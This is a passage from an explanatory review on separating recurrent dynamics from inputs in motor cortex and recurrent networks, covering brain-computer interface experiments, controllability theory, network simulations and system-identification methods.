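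The experiment rules out the possibility that, over an hour or two, the motor cortex passively follows signals that the animal can rearrange freely. Either the motor cortex itself limits how its activity can change, or the animal can't freely rearrange the signals in that time.

### When people keep a cursor moving

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, used a similar interface to ask whether the motor cortex runs by itself during a movement. On the autonomous account, outside input is negligible once a movement has begun, so different movements must start from different states to follow different paths.

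The two participants, JJ and RD, had lost the use of their hands after spinal cord injuries. Electrodes recorded activity in their motor cortex as they attempted to control a joystick or point a finger, and a decoder converted this activity into cursor velocity. Yin and colleagues varied the decoder's gain, which sets how far the cursor moves for a given amount of activity. At high gain, JJ reached the target in 0.43 seconds on average and RD in 0.79. At low gain, both took about two seconds and had to sustain their effort. Lowering the gain is a mild form of decoder remapping, since the same patterns move the cursor in a given direction but have to last longer.

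In both conditions the activity changed quickly at first. The speed of change then dropped by about 92% and stayed near its resting level, even though the cursor was still moving. The participants hadn't stopped trying, since their neural activity in the last 300 milliseconds before a slow movement reached its target still indicated the target's direction well above chance.

Fast and slow movements in the same direction started from similar states and passed through a similar initial burst, but their states then diverged. In the steady phase, only about 5% of neurons differed significantly between the two conditions for any given target, but these neurons varied from target to target, and more than 40% of neurons differed for at least one target. Two runs of an autonomous system that are in the same state should continue in the same way, apart from noise. Yin and colleagues conclude that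 the motor cortex was receiving different inputs in the two conditions.

Yin and colleagues considered an alternative in which a single nonlinear flow field carries the neural activity for fast and slow movements into different regions, each with its own local dynamics. To test it, they fitted a model that can switch between several linear systems. If the alternative were right, the model should need at least three systems, one for the initial burst and one for each kind of steady phase. Two were enough, and with three or more, the model switched between them with no consistent timing from trial to trial. They acknowledge that this doesn't exclude every nonlinear autonomous system.

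RD also completed two control tasks. In one, the gain changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so he couldn't prepare for it. In the other, the gain stayed the same but some targets were farther away. The main pattern appeared in both, which makes anticipation and gain unlikely explanations.

The evidence for inputs is reasonably good but indirect. The recordings averaged about 136 neurons per session in JJ and 151 in RD, a tiny fraction of those in the motor cortex, so two states that looked the same may have differed in unrecorded neurons. The computer also helped steer the cursor in the fast condition. Nobody knows where the inputs came from, and neither man had normal feeling in his hands. Sight of the cursor is an obvious candidate, but Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the cursor's position had only a weak effect on the motor cortex when the arm was still.

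They also draw a conclusion that conflicts with the monkey experiment. They accept that the intrinsic manifold limits which patterns people can easily produce, but say their results suggest "there are no constraints on the dynamical trajectories" between points on it. They don't discuss the reversal experiment, and their data can't support so broad a claim. Nobody asked JJ or RD to make their neural activity take a different route through the manifold, let alone to reverse it. In both conditions their activity started along much the same path, and in the slow condition it stayed longer near the end of that path.

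The two sets of results are compatible if we drop that claim. Yin and colleagues have evidence that inputs affect how long the activity stays in a region, and Oby and colleagues have evidence that an animal can't easily change the order in which the activity passes through regions. Similarly, a person can supply a sustained input to a pendulum by holding it at the end of its swing for as long as they like, but its state still can't go round the loop anticlockwise.

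## Can new inputs alone make a network with fixed weights follow new paths?

A network with fixed recurrent weights can follow any path if every unit receives its own input and the inputs can be as strong as necessary. To see why, take the linear network

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where A holds the recurrent weights and B the input weights. As with the single unit earlier, the input at each step has to supply the difference between where the recurrent weights alone would take the state and the next state on the chosen path x*:

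B u(t) = x*(t+1) − A x*(t)

When the inputs can drive each dimension independently, this equation has a solution at every step of every path. The recurrent weights affect only how strong the input must be. The same is true of a tanh network if the path keeps each unit's activity between −1 and 1, because one can apply the inverse of tanh to the next state before solving for the input.

Most networks have fewer inputs than units. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network had 1,000 units and three inputs, so at any one step the inputs could push the state in only three directions. Most paths require a push at some step that no combination of those directions can produce, so no input can keep the network on them.

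### Running a rotation backwards

Suppose a network has two units, each with its own input, and at every step the recurrent weights rotate the state 20 degrees anticlockwise and shrink its distance from zero by 5%. Without input, the state spirals in to zero. A small input, of size 0.05 per step, can keep it moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, because the weights already produce the rotation and the input only has to replace the lost 5%.

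Going round the circle backwards takes an input about 13 times as large as going in the natural direction. From the state (1, 0), the recurrent weights alone lead to (0.89, 0.32), but the next state on the reversed path is (0.94, −0.34). The input has to make up the difference, about (0.05, −0.67), which has a size of 0.67.

This input points almost at right angles to the current state. The state turns by 20 degrees at each step, so the input has to turn by 20 degrees too, and it points in 18 different directions over a full circle. In a linear network like this one, a constant input only moves the centre of the spiral, however strong it is, and the state still travels anticlockwise around the new centre.

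An input that depends on the current state can do it. If u(t) = G x(t) for some fixed matrix G, the update rule becomes

x(t+1) = (A + BG) x(t)

With the right G, the network runs clockwise from any starting state, even though A hasn't changed. As before, the network has new dynamics if the analyst counts the feedback loop as part of it, and only a new input otherwise.

The table compares this network with one that rotates the state in the same way but shrinks it to a tenth of its length at each step, so that almost nothing of the earlier state remains.

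| Movement on the circle of radius 1 | Input size, shrinkage 0.95 | Input size, shrinkage 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees in the natural direction | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Staying still | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 20 degrees backwards | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Reversal takes a stronger input in the second, forgetful network than in the first, even though the second network's recurrent weights hardly favour either direction. The weights' influence shows in the difference between the input strengths needed for the two directions, which is large in the first network and tiny in the second. If no input could exceed 0.7, the first network could circle both ways, but the second couldn't circle at this radius at all. An experimenter who tested only the backward path would wrongly conclude that the second network had the stronger internal dynamics.

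With inputs limited to 0.1, the first network can slow its rotation to about 15 degrees per step or speed it up to 25, but it can't stop at this radius. It can still rotate backwards at full speed on a circle of radius 0.15, because smaller circles require smaller inputs. So whether the network can reverse depends partly on the size of the path the experimenter asks for.

### Reaching a state without choosing the path

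If only the first unit receives input, the network can still get from any state to any other in two steps. To move the network from zero to (0, 1), for example, an input of 3.08 raises the first unit's activity. The rotation then passes part of that activity to the second unit, and an input of −2.75 cancels what remains in the first. In general, a linear network with N units can reach every state if the columns of B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B together span all N dimensions.

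But the state can no longer go clockwise round a circle, however large the input. From (1, 0), the recurrent weights alone set the second unit's next value to 0.32, but the reversed path needs −0.34. Elsewhere on the circle, too, the second unit's activity rises only when the first unit's activity is more than about a third of the second's, so the state has to go up on the right and down on the left, which is anticlockwise. The frictionless pendulum has the same restriction.

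This network passes the standard test for controllability, and there are still simple paths that no input can produce.

### The energy needed to reach a state

Control theorists measure an input by its energy, the sum of its squared size over all steps. This energy is a mathematical quantity, but strong inputs also raise physical concerns. *Linear Dynamics & Control of Brain Networks* (2019) mentions heat and electrical damage to tissue, and the battery life of implanted stimulators.

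The energy needed to reach a state depends on a matrix called the controllability Gramian. For a journey of K steps, *Gramian-based reachability metrics for bilinear networks* (2015) gives it as

Γ = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + … + A^(K−1) BBᵀ (Aᵀ)^(K−1)

where ᵀ turns a matrix's rows into columns. The first term represents the last input, which acts directly on the final state. Each later term represents an earlier input, whose effect the recurrent weights have carried forward. If Γ has an inverse, the least energy that takes the network from zero to a state x is

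E = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ x

An eigenvalue of Γ measures how easily inputs can move the state along the matching eigenvector. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, there are states that no input can reach. If it is tiny but positive, inputs can reach every state in principle, but reaching some of them takes enormous input energy. *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks* (2019) reports that the smallest eigenvalue can be extremely small for models built from the brain's wiring, so even a network proven to be controllable may be very hard to control in practice.

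Recurrent weights can also reduce the energy needed to reach a state. In the rotation with one input, getting from zero to (0, 1) takes an energy of 17 in two steps but only 0.25 in 18 steps, because the rotation has time to carry many small inputs from the first unit to the second. Recurrent weights help less with states that the network tends to leave. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) points out that moving a stable network away from zero takes more energy than bringing it back, since it returns by itself.

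The Gramian doesn't capture the order in which states are visited, which is what a reversal experiment tests. In the rotation with two inputs, Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so all states at the same distance from zero take the same energy to reach, and the large difference between clockwise and anticlockwise travel is hidden. This is because the formula gives the energy for whichever route takes the least. From (1, 0), for example, one step backwards takes an energy of 0.45, but the same state can be reached by going 17 steps round the circle in the natural direction, which takes about 0.04 in total.

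Cursor experiments don't require full control of the network's state, because only the decoder's output has to be right. *Data-Driven Control of Complex Networks* (2020) calls a network with output y = Cx target controllable when the matrix CΓCᵀ has an inverse. A two-dimensional cursor velocity can be controllable in this sense even when most of the network's dimensions are not.

### A new decoder for a network with frozen recurrent weights

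*Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* (Gurnani, Liu and Brunton, 2026) tested how much new inputs can change the activity of a trained nonlinear network. It simulated the monkey experiments in which a new decoder changed how neural activity moved a cursor. The networks had to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, and a fixed decoder converted the units' activity into the cursor's velocity.

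Each network received the target's position and a start signal, which stayed constant within each phase of a trial. It also received feedback about the distance and direction from the cursor to the target. During initial training, both the recurrent and input weights changed, and small unexpected cursor movements encouraged the networks to use the feedback. The trained networks reached the target on every trial, even after larger cursor jumps. Their activity varied mostly within eight dimensions, which Gurnani and colleagues took as the intrinsic manifold.

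They then replaced the decoder with new ones, 170 within the manifold and 135 outside it. They chose decoders that still let the existing activity move the cursor at a reasonable speed, though not necessarily towards the target. They froze the recurrent weights and retrained the input weights for 200 trials, so any improvement had to come from input plasticity.

A trial counted as a hit if the cursor's distance to the target fell to 10% of the original distance or less, even if the cursor didn't stop there. The researchers normalised the improvement by dividing the gain in hit rate by the largest possible gain, so 1 means the network no longer missed and 0 means it hadn't improved.

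| Median result after retraining the input weights | Within-manifold decoders | Outside-manifold decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised improvement in hit rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Learning speed, from a curve fitted to the hit rate | 24 | 12 |
| Time to reach the target, in steps | 441 | 554 |

New inputs were therefore enough to learn most within-manifold decoders but only partly enough for outside-manifold decoders, much as in the monkeys. The two groups' learning speeds overlapped, falling mostly between 8 and 50 for within-manifold decoders and between 6 and 20 for outside-manifold decoders. Some within-manifold decoders were consistently hard to learn, even when the targets came in a different order.

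The activity kept nearly the same statistical structure after learning. The share of its variance inside the original manifold fell by a median of 0.03 for within-manifold decoders and 0.07 for outside-manifold decoders. The similarity between how variance was distributed across the manifold's dimensions before and after learning was 0.97 for within-manifold decoders and 0.94 for outside-manifold decoders, where 1 means identical.

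But the paths through the manifold changed. At the states the network visited, retraining changed the flow by an average of about 15% of its original size for within-manifold decoders and 21% for the others. Changes of this size can add up over a reach, because each step starts where the last one ended. They were concentrated along the directions that the new decoder converted into movement, where the flow changed by 90% and 119%, respectively.

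Much of the learning came from changing the constant, target-specific inputs, although the paper's title emphasizes feedback. When Gurnani and colleagues retrained only the feedback weights, the median improvement was just 0.22 within the manifold and 0.16 outside it. They think changing the inputs is an essential part of learning, and probably the larger part.

### What changes when the recurrent weights can learn

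To test the alternative, Gurnani and colleagues froze the input weights and retrained the recurrent ones, with 35 new decoders of each kind. The networks recovered almost perfectly and learned both kinds equally well. Their activity changed more, especially with outside-manifold decoders, where it left the original manifold and gained variance in directions that the new decoder used.

A network has far more recurrent weights than input weights, which might have explained why changing the recurrent weights produced better learning. The researchers tested this with networks whose recurrent matrix was a sum of four simple components, leaving about 800 adjustable numbers, compared with 700 for input plasticity. These networks also learned both kinds of decoder equally well, so learning seems to depend more on which weights can change than on how many.

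The monkeys struggled with outside-manifold decoders and kept a stable repertoire of activity patterns, and both findings fit input plasticity better than recurrent plasticity. In a reply to reviewers, Gurnani and colleagues compared how much of the original variance in the manifold remained after learning. At the same percentile of each distribution, 94% remained with input plasticity, 90% in the monkeys and 78% with recurrent plasticity. Input plasticity matched the monkeys less closely on variance along the original decoder's directions, which changed by about 40% in the model but by only 5 to 20% in the monkeys.

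This favours input plasticity as the explanation for learning within an hour or two, but doesn't exclude a contribution from recurrent plasticity. Gurnani and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models with recurrent plasticity produced a difference between the two kinds of decoder in other ways, such as by giving the network imperfect information about its errors. Their own networks may have learned everything so easily partly because the learning rule was more effective than the brain's, although the team used noisy trial-by-trial updates and got the same result at slower learning rates.

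### Does controllability predict which decoders are easy?

In a nonlinear network, how easily an input can move the state depends on where the state is. Gurnani and colleagues therefore calculated controllability locally, at 300 or more states the network had visited. At each state, they combined the directions in which an input pushes the network directly with the directions in which the recurrent dynamics then carry that push. Only a few directions were easy to control. They then measured how much each new decoder relied on the most controllable directions (typically ten), relative to a decoder that suited the network's existing activity. The median was 0.71 for within-manifold decoders and 0.29 for the others.

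This overlap, together with the change in the feedback-driven part of the flow, accounted for 52% of the variation in learning speed in held-out data. Three models based on geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, accounted for 19 to 26%. All of these models also used each decoder's class, which makes learning speed much easier to predict. After the researchers subtracted each class's average, the dynamical measures accounted for 19% of the remaining variation in learning speed and 30% of the remaining variation in hit-rate improvement. The geometric measures predicted no better than the class averages.

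So the dynamics help to explain why some within-manifold decoders are harder to learn than others, but most of that variation remains unexplained. Of the two measures, only controllability could help an experimenter predict whether a decoder will be learnable, because calculating the change in feedback-driven flow requires comparing the network before and after retraining.

Gurnani and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the number of input channels. They placed a second network, the controller, between the cursor feedback and the main network. The controller sent its output through either 4 or 12 channels, whose weights to the main network stayed fixed during learning. The main network's activity had a similar number of dimensions in both cases. With 4 channels, outside-manifold decoders were again harder to learn, and making the controller larger didn't help. With 12 channels,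 the networks learned both kinds of decoder well.

Two networks can therefore have equally low-dimensional activity in a familiar task but differ greatly in what they can learn. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the inputs, because the researchers trained the main network with its own controller from the start, and its recurrent weights could have developed differently. It is still better evidence than the regression, because the researchers deliberately varied the inputs.

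In the assessment published with the paper, the journal eLife called the study important and its evidence convincing. One reviewer wanted more analysis of controllability and of the difference between input and recurrent plasticity. Another found no major weaknesses but pointed out that the criteria for selecting decoders might be related to how quickly the network learns them. The June 2026 version came out before any revision. Feedback in the model arrives instantly, whereas visual feedback in an animal takes about 60 milliseconds. A delay would be a particular problem for a reversal like the one in the rotation example, because the input has to turn with the state. A late input points in an outdated direction unless the controller can predict where the state will be.

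### Aiming somewhere else

Learning may not even require new input weights. If a cursor moves up whenever a monkey intends to reach left, the monkey can learn to intend a leftward reach when it wants the cursor to go up. In this strategy, called re-aiming, the animal searches among commands it already has, so neither the recurrent weights nor the input weights have to change.

Menendez and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, modelled the motor cortex as a randomly connected network of 256 units driven by a few command variables that stayed constant during each movement. They searched for the command that brought the decoder's output closest to the desired value after one second, with a penalty for strong inputs. They adjusted only two variables, the same two that had driven the network while they estimated its intrinsic manifold.

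Re-aiming usually gave good control with the 100 within-manifold decoders and poor control with the 100 outside-manifold decoders. The activity patterns that the allowed commands could produce lay almost entirely inside the manifold. On this account, the manifold exists partly because the inputs vary in only a few ways during the familiar task, and the recurrent weights may permit many patterns that nobody has recorded.

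To test this, Menendez and colleagues gave the network more command variables without changing its recurrent weights. With about 15 to 20, the network controlled outside-manifold decoders as accurately as it had controlled within-manifold decoders with two. Some networks with different connectivity needed fewer than ten. The extra variables might explain why monkeys take days to learn these decoders, since an animal has to search a much larger space for useful commands.

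Extra command variables didn't help one network control outside-manifold decoders. Menendez and colleagues had trained this network only to make reaches, and its recurrent matrix had come to depend on just a few components. Both this network and the random networks performed poorly with two command variables. The cause in the random networks was therefore mainly their restricted inputs, while in this network the recurrent weights were also an obstacle.

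The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory in recordings from monkeys. Because firing rates can't fall below zero, the available patterns form a cone that extends away from zero in one general direction. Under a new decoder, the cursor should move best towards targets that match this direction. In the model, the correlation between the cursor's best progress and the angle from the favoured direction was −0.66. In 46 sessions from three monkeys it was −0.41, so the bias was present but weaker. The model no longer reproduced the bias when the researchers let its firing rates go negative.

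Re-aiming can also look like the adjustment of individual neurons. In some experiments, researchers rotate the direction in which half of the recorded neurons move the cursor. Those neurons then change their activity more than the others, as if the brain had found and corrected the affected cells. The model showed the same effect when it used more than two command variables, although nothing in it adjusted individual neurons. It didn't reproduce some slower changes, such as neurons outside the decoder falling silent late in learning. Menendez and colleagues suggest that synaptic changes within the motor cortex may occur alongside re-aiming on that longer timescale.

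The theory covers which commands would work best, but not how an animal finds them. Its main version also leaves out the order of activity patterns, because it considers only the output at the end of one second. Keeping a command constant can seriously limit how activity changes over time. *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (2024) gives an example of a linear network that varying inputs can steer to any state. Over a particular length of time, however, no constant input can move it from zero to any other state. The same is true over 18 steps for a network that rotates its state by 20 degrees at each step without shrinking it. By the end, the network has rotated each step's input by a different amount, so the inputs are spread evenly around a full circle and add up to zero.

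Menendez and colleagues also simulated a version of their model in which feedback continuously updated the command, and outside-manifold decoders were still harder to learn with few variables. This version is closer to the model of Gurnani and colleagues, who retrained the input weights and measured how the flow changed along the whole path. In both models, having few independent inputs limits what the network can learn quickly.

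### What this implies for a failed reversal

Neither group trained its networks to reverse a trajectory. Gurnani and colleagues suggest that the monkeys failed to run their neural activity backwards because doing so would have required a massive reorganisation of the dynamics within one session. As a rough comparison, learning a new decoder changed the flow in their networks by 15 to 21%, whereas exactly reversing the flow at a state point changes it by 200%. However, the 15 to 21% is only the change that those decoders led to, and may be well below the most that new inputs could achieve.

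The rotation example shows why such a failure can't be attributed to the weights or the inputs alone. With two inputs limited to 0.1, the network can't run backwards at radius 1. It could if the inputs were allowed to reach 0.67, or, with the limit still at 0.1, if the recurrent weights rotated the state the other way. When the network has only one input, adding a second helps, even though strengthening the first doesn't.

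In an artificial network, a researcher can find out which restriction on the input prevents a reversed path by removing all the restrictions and restoring them one at a time. The researcher first gives every unit its own unlimited input and calculates what each step of the reversed path requires. The second stage allows only the input channels that the network was trained with. If the path is still possible, the third stage also limits the input to the sizes that the network ordinarily receives. A path that becomes impossible at the second stage needs more or different channels, and one that fails only at the third needs stronger input. Running the same calculation for the natural direction shows how much of the difficulty comes from the direction of travel. If both directions are equally difficult, the inputs are weak and the network does not strongly favor either direction.

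To apply this test to a monkey, researchers would have to measure most of the signals entering its motor cortex and know how much the animal can change them.

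## Can the two influences be separated from recordings alone?

Neuroscientists rarely know a circuit's weights or all of its inputs. They usually have recordings from some of its neurons and perhaps a list of the stimuli. As an earlier example showed, a slowly changing input can then make a unit with hardly any memory seem to have a long one. The problem is clearest in a unit with no recurrent connection, which just copies its input:

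x(t+1) = u(t)

If a unit has a self-weight of zero and simply copies its current input, its successive states are as correlated as its successive inputs. When that correlation is 0.9, a researcher who records only the states and regresses each one on the previous one would wrongly estimate a self-weight of 0.9.

More data wouldn't help. If the input follows the rule u(t) = 0.9 u(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is fresh noise, then substituting it into the unit's equation gives

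x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + e(t)

This is also the equation of a unit that really has a self-weight of 0.9 and receives white noise. The two units produce the same statistics, so no analysis of the state alone can tell them apart. Pushing the state would distinguish them, because after one step the effect of the push is gone from the copying unit, while 90% of it remains in the other. Without a push, the researcher needs other information, such as a record of the input, repeated trials or knowledge of the wiring.

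### Rotations without recurrent connections

More complicated patterns can mislead in the same way. During reaching, activity in the motor cortex rotates through a regular sequence, and many researchers have assumed that recurrent connections there generate the rotation. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested this assumption on artificial networks that controlled a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks received feedback about the arm's joints and muscles with a 50-millisecond delay. Some networks had recurrent connections within both layers, while in others these connections were fixed at zero throughout training. Both kinds learned to hold the arm steady against sudden loads and to reach for targets.

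To measure rotation, the researchers reduced the activity to six dimensions and fitted a matrix that predicts the rate of change from the current state. They fitted the matrix once restricted to rotation and once without restriction. The table shows the fraction of variance each fit explained.

| Activity | Rotation only | Any linear dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrence, holding posture | 0.55 | 0.83 |
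| Network without recurrence, holding posture | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Network with recurrence, reaching | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Network without recurrence, reaching | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Monkey motor cortex, holding posture | 0.41 | 0.50 |

They compared these values with fits to artificial data that had the same correlations but were otherwise random. In the networks without recurrence, the rotation-only fits were significantly better than chance in both tasks, but the unrestricted fits were not. Recurrent connections therefore made a difference, but rotation didn't require them. The monkeys' values are closer to those of the networks without recurrence, but noise in the recordings would also lower the fit, so this doesn't show that the motor cortex lacks recurrence.

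The rotation in these networks came from the arm. When a load displaces the arm and the network brings it back, joint angle and velocity trace a loop, as a pendulum's do. The sensory signals predicted the output layer's activity almost perfectly. Rotation was much weaker when the arm followed a target at constant speed.

### Adding the input to the regression

If the researcher has recorded the input as well as the state, the natural next step is to fit

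x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

by least squares. For the copying unit, this correctly gives a self-weight of 0 and an input weight of 1. The correlation between state and input makes the estimates less precise, because the state already predicts 81% of the input's variance and only the other 19% helps to separate the two. With a noisy unit, the researcher needs about five times as many steps as with an uncorrelated input.

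This regression also requires a recording of the whole state. Suppose the input goes to an unrecorded unit, which passes it to the recorded unit one step later. The recorded activity is then y(t+1) = u(t−1). If successive inputs again have a correlation of 0.9, regressing y(t+1) on y(t) and u(t) gives each a weight of 0.50 and accounts for about 90% of the variance. The regression fits well even though the recorded unit has no connection to itself and receives nothing directly from the input.

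### Recovering the hidden state first

Subspace identification deals with unrecorded units by estimating the hidden state before it estimates the weights. The model has an extra equation for the recordings y(t):

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The method works because the past can affect future recordings only through the present state. At each step, the researcher collects a window of past recordings and inputs and a window of future ones. A regression predicts the future recordings from the past window and the future inputs. Subtracting the future inputs' contribution from this prediction leaves the part that the past predicts. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns, shows how many dimensions this part has and estimates the state at each step. Ordinary regression then gives A, B and C.

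In the relay example, this method finds two hidden dimensions and a matrix A whose eigenvalues are both zero, which correctly describes a network that forgets everything after two steps. The hidden dimensions don't have to correspond to particular units, since any invertible mixture of them fits the recordings equally well. Researchers should compare the eigenvalues, because they are the same for every such mixture.

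Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024) applied this approach to recordings of neural activity and behaviour with measured inputs, using a linear method called IPSID. They identified two risks. Researchers may mistake an input's dynamics for the brain's. They may also attribute dynamics to a brain region that are absent from that region's activity, because a task instruction may predict an animal's behaviour directly and the model is fitted to predict behaviour. Their later paper *BRAID* also describes this second risk.

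BRAID is a nonlinear successor to IPSID. It trains one recurrent network to update an estimate of the brain's state from each new recording, and another to forecast the state several steps ahead from that estimate and the inputs alone. The forecasting network estimates the intrinsic dynamics. Predicting one step ahead is a weaker test because each new recording corrects the model's errors.

Vahidi and colleagues tested BRAID on three types of simulated system, with ten random examples of each. The systems were nonlinear in places, but their recurrent dynamics were linear, so the researchers could compare the estimated eigenvalues with the true ones. BRAID's estimates were more accurate than those of IPSID or DPAD, a nonlinear method that ignores inputs.

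| Method | Behaviour | Neural activity |
|---|---|---|
| IPSID (linear, with inputs) | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| DPAD (nonlinear, without inputs) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BRAID (nonlinear, with inputs) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| True model | 0.87 | 0.89 |

This system was nonlinear only in the link between its state and behaviour, so a linear model was good enough for the neural activity. Ignoring the inputs made predictions of both neural activity and behaviour much worse.

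The next test of BRAID used recordings from the motor cortex of a reaching monkey, with the target's location as the input. With a 16-dimensional state, BRAID's forecasts of the hand's movement 200 milliseconds ahead had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual movement, compared with 0.67 for DPAD. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true dynamics. The target's location also reveals where the hand is going, whether or not that information is entering the motor cortex at the time. The better forecasts therefore show that the input is informative, but not that BRAID has separated it correctly from the intrinsic dynamics.

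### Comparing one system with another

Sometimes researchers only want to know whether two systems have similar dynamics. Dynamical Similarity Analysis, or DSA, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits each system with a linear transition matrix, usually after adding dimensions to capture nonlinear behaviour. It then finds the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together:

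distance = min over C of ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖

A DSA distance of zero means the fitted dynamics are the same apart from the choice of axes. But DSA ignores inputs, so two identical networks can seem different if they receive different inputs.

InputDSA, from Huang and colleagues, uses subspace identification to estimate both A and B for each system. It then aligns the systems by comparing B, AB, A²B and so on, which describe the effect of a brief input immediately and at each later step. After finding the best alignment, it calculates separate distances for the recurrent and input parts.

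To test it, Huang and colleagues built four kinds of 20-unit network by pairing each of two recurrent matrices with each of two input matrices. They recorded only two dimensions of each network's activity, with added noise, and checked whether networks with the same matrix were close together. The table shows silhouette scores from one example. A score of 1 means perfectly distinct groups, and 0 means no clear grouping.

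| Fitting method | Grouping by recurrent matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without inputs | 0.60 | not estimated |
| Regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification with inputs | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also performed best across 100 repetitions. Ordinary regression was especially poor at estimating the input matrix, as expected when inputs also reach the recorded units through unrecorded ones.

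Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the true input isn't available. In networks trained to reach for targets, they replaced it with related signals, such as the networks' own actions. The distances between recurrent parts stayed close to those calculated with the true input, and even replacing the input with random numbers worked fairly well. Distances between input parts were less reliable.

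The estimates of A could still be wrong, because the distances between networks can be accurate even when the missing input biases every network's estimate, as long as it biases them all in the same way. The comparison is riskier when the networks receive inputs with different statistics. For example, if nobody recorded the inputs, two identical copying units whose inputs have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 would seem to have self-weights of 0.9 and 0.5.

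Huang and colleagues used InputDSA on four of the rats from the decision experiment by Luo and colleagues. The inputs' estimated ability to move the neural state, measured by the size of the controllability Gramian, fell by a median of 48% after the estimated moment of commitment. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that the clicks dominate early and the autonomous dynamics later. Ordinary regression on the same data didn't reveal the change. The researchers had smoothed the activity over several hundred milliseconds before fitting the models, which makes any signal look more persistent. The comparison between the two periods is therefore more reliable than the estimated persistence in either one.

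### Using the differences between trials

Repeated trials offer a way to estimate recurrent dynamics without measuring the input. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, treat the differences between trials as small natural pushes. If an animal receives the same stimulus many times, one can average its neural trajectories and subtract the average from each trial. The remainder, r(t), is called the residual. If the input is the same on every trial, it cancels out, and for small residuals

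r(t+1) ≈ J(t) r(t) + noise

where J(t) is the recurrent Jacobian along the average trajectory. Regressing each residual on the previous one gives an estimate of J(t).

This method can distinguish the copying unit from the unit with a self-weight of 0.9. Suppose both receive a slowly changing input that is identical on every trial, plus a little private noise. The copying unit's residuals disappear after one step, so the slope is zero. In the recurrent unit, 90% of each residual carries over, so the slope is 0.9. The method also avoids the main problem with artificial pushes, because these deviations occur naturally.

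Measurement noise makes the recurrence look weaker than it is. If the noise has the same variance as the residuals, the slope for the recurrent unit falls from 0.9 to 0.45. An earlier residual can correct the estimate, because noise that is independent at each step doesn't change the covariance between steps. That covariance is 0.9 times the residuals' true variance at one step apart and 0.81 times at two steps apart, so dividing the second by the first recovers the slope of 0.9. Subspace identification reduces the effect of noise in a similar way when it uses past recordings as predictors.

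Residuals can also help distinguish between theories of decision-making. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026), citing Galgali and colleagues, describes three models that can produce indistinguishable trajectories. In one, an input moves the state while the recurrent dynamics pull it back towards a single stable point, so small residuals should shrink in every direction. In another, the state accumulates evidence along a line attractor, so small residuals should persist along the line. In the third, the state falls into one of two stable points, so small residuals should grow near the boundary between them.

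The method fails if the input varies between trials. Suppose the copying unit receives an extra signal that differs between trials but changes slowly within each one, perhaps because the animal is more alert on some trials. Subtracting the average doesn't remove this signal. If its successive values have a correlation of 0.9, the residuals again give an estimated self-weight of 0.9.

### When both explanations fit

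A change in the inputs and a change in the recurrent dynamics can each explain the same data, as Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found with the prefrontal recordings described earlier.

A change in weights and a change in input can lead to the same final activity through different time courses. Suppose that in one context a single unit has a self-weight of 0.8 and receives a constant input of 1, so its activity rises from 0 to 5. In another context, it rises to 10. The self-weight might have increased to 0.9, or the input might have doubled to 2. After five steps, the activity would be 4.1 with the larger self-weight and 6.7 with the larger input.

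But this test works only if the researcher knows that the input is constant. If the input instead followed u(t) = 1 + 0.1 x(t), it would grow gradually from 1 to 2 as the activity rises. The unit with a self-weight of 0.8 would then follow exactly the same path as one with a self-weight of 0.9 and a constant input. A model that allows any time course for the input can therefore produce the same activity as a change in the recurrent weights.

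*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that its analyses also could not distinguish context-dependent changes in recurrent dynamics from changes in how sensory inputs affected the circuit. The paper suggests that simultaneous recordings from large neural populations and newer methods for estimating their dynamics might together help. It also says that some recurrent effects may be too fast for the recordings to resolve. If activity circulates through a loop several times within one measurement interval, its effect will look like an immediate response to the input.

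### When the input depends on the state

Measuring every input still isn't enough if the inputs depend too closely on the state. As in the rotation example, an input that follows the state acts like a recurrent connection. If a unit with self-weight a and input weight b receives the input u(t) = g x(t), the recordings determine only the sum a + bg, so regression has no unique solution for a and b. For example, if g = 0.9, a unit with no self-weight and an input weight of 1 behaves exactly like one with a self-weight of 0.9 and no input weight. Huang and colleagues list inputs that are a linear function of the state, or synchronised with it, among the limits of InputDSA.

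This problem is common in brains and agents because their outputs affect what they sense next. For example, the networks without recurrent connections that controlled an arm were still part of a loop, because their activity moved the arm and the arm's movement changed their input. Unpredictable disturbances, such as sudden loads on the arm, make the two influences easier to separate because they change the input in ways that the network's state doesn't predict.

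In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested how much difference good measurements make in a simulated larval zebrafish whose entire circuit they knew. The fish responded to moving patterns, and they had noise-free recordings of all 36 neural units they wanted to predict, together with the sensory drive.

Without its sensory drive, the simulated fish's true circuit predicted the fish's activity less accurately than a naive forecast based on average past activity. The circuit's activity dies away without input, but in the simulated fish the continuing stimulus kept it going. A researcher who ranked models by prediction error would therefore have rejected the correct one. When the sensory drive was restored, the true circuit's error was practically zero.

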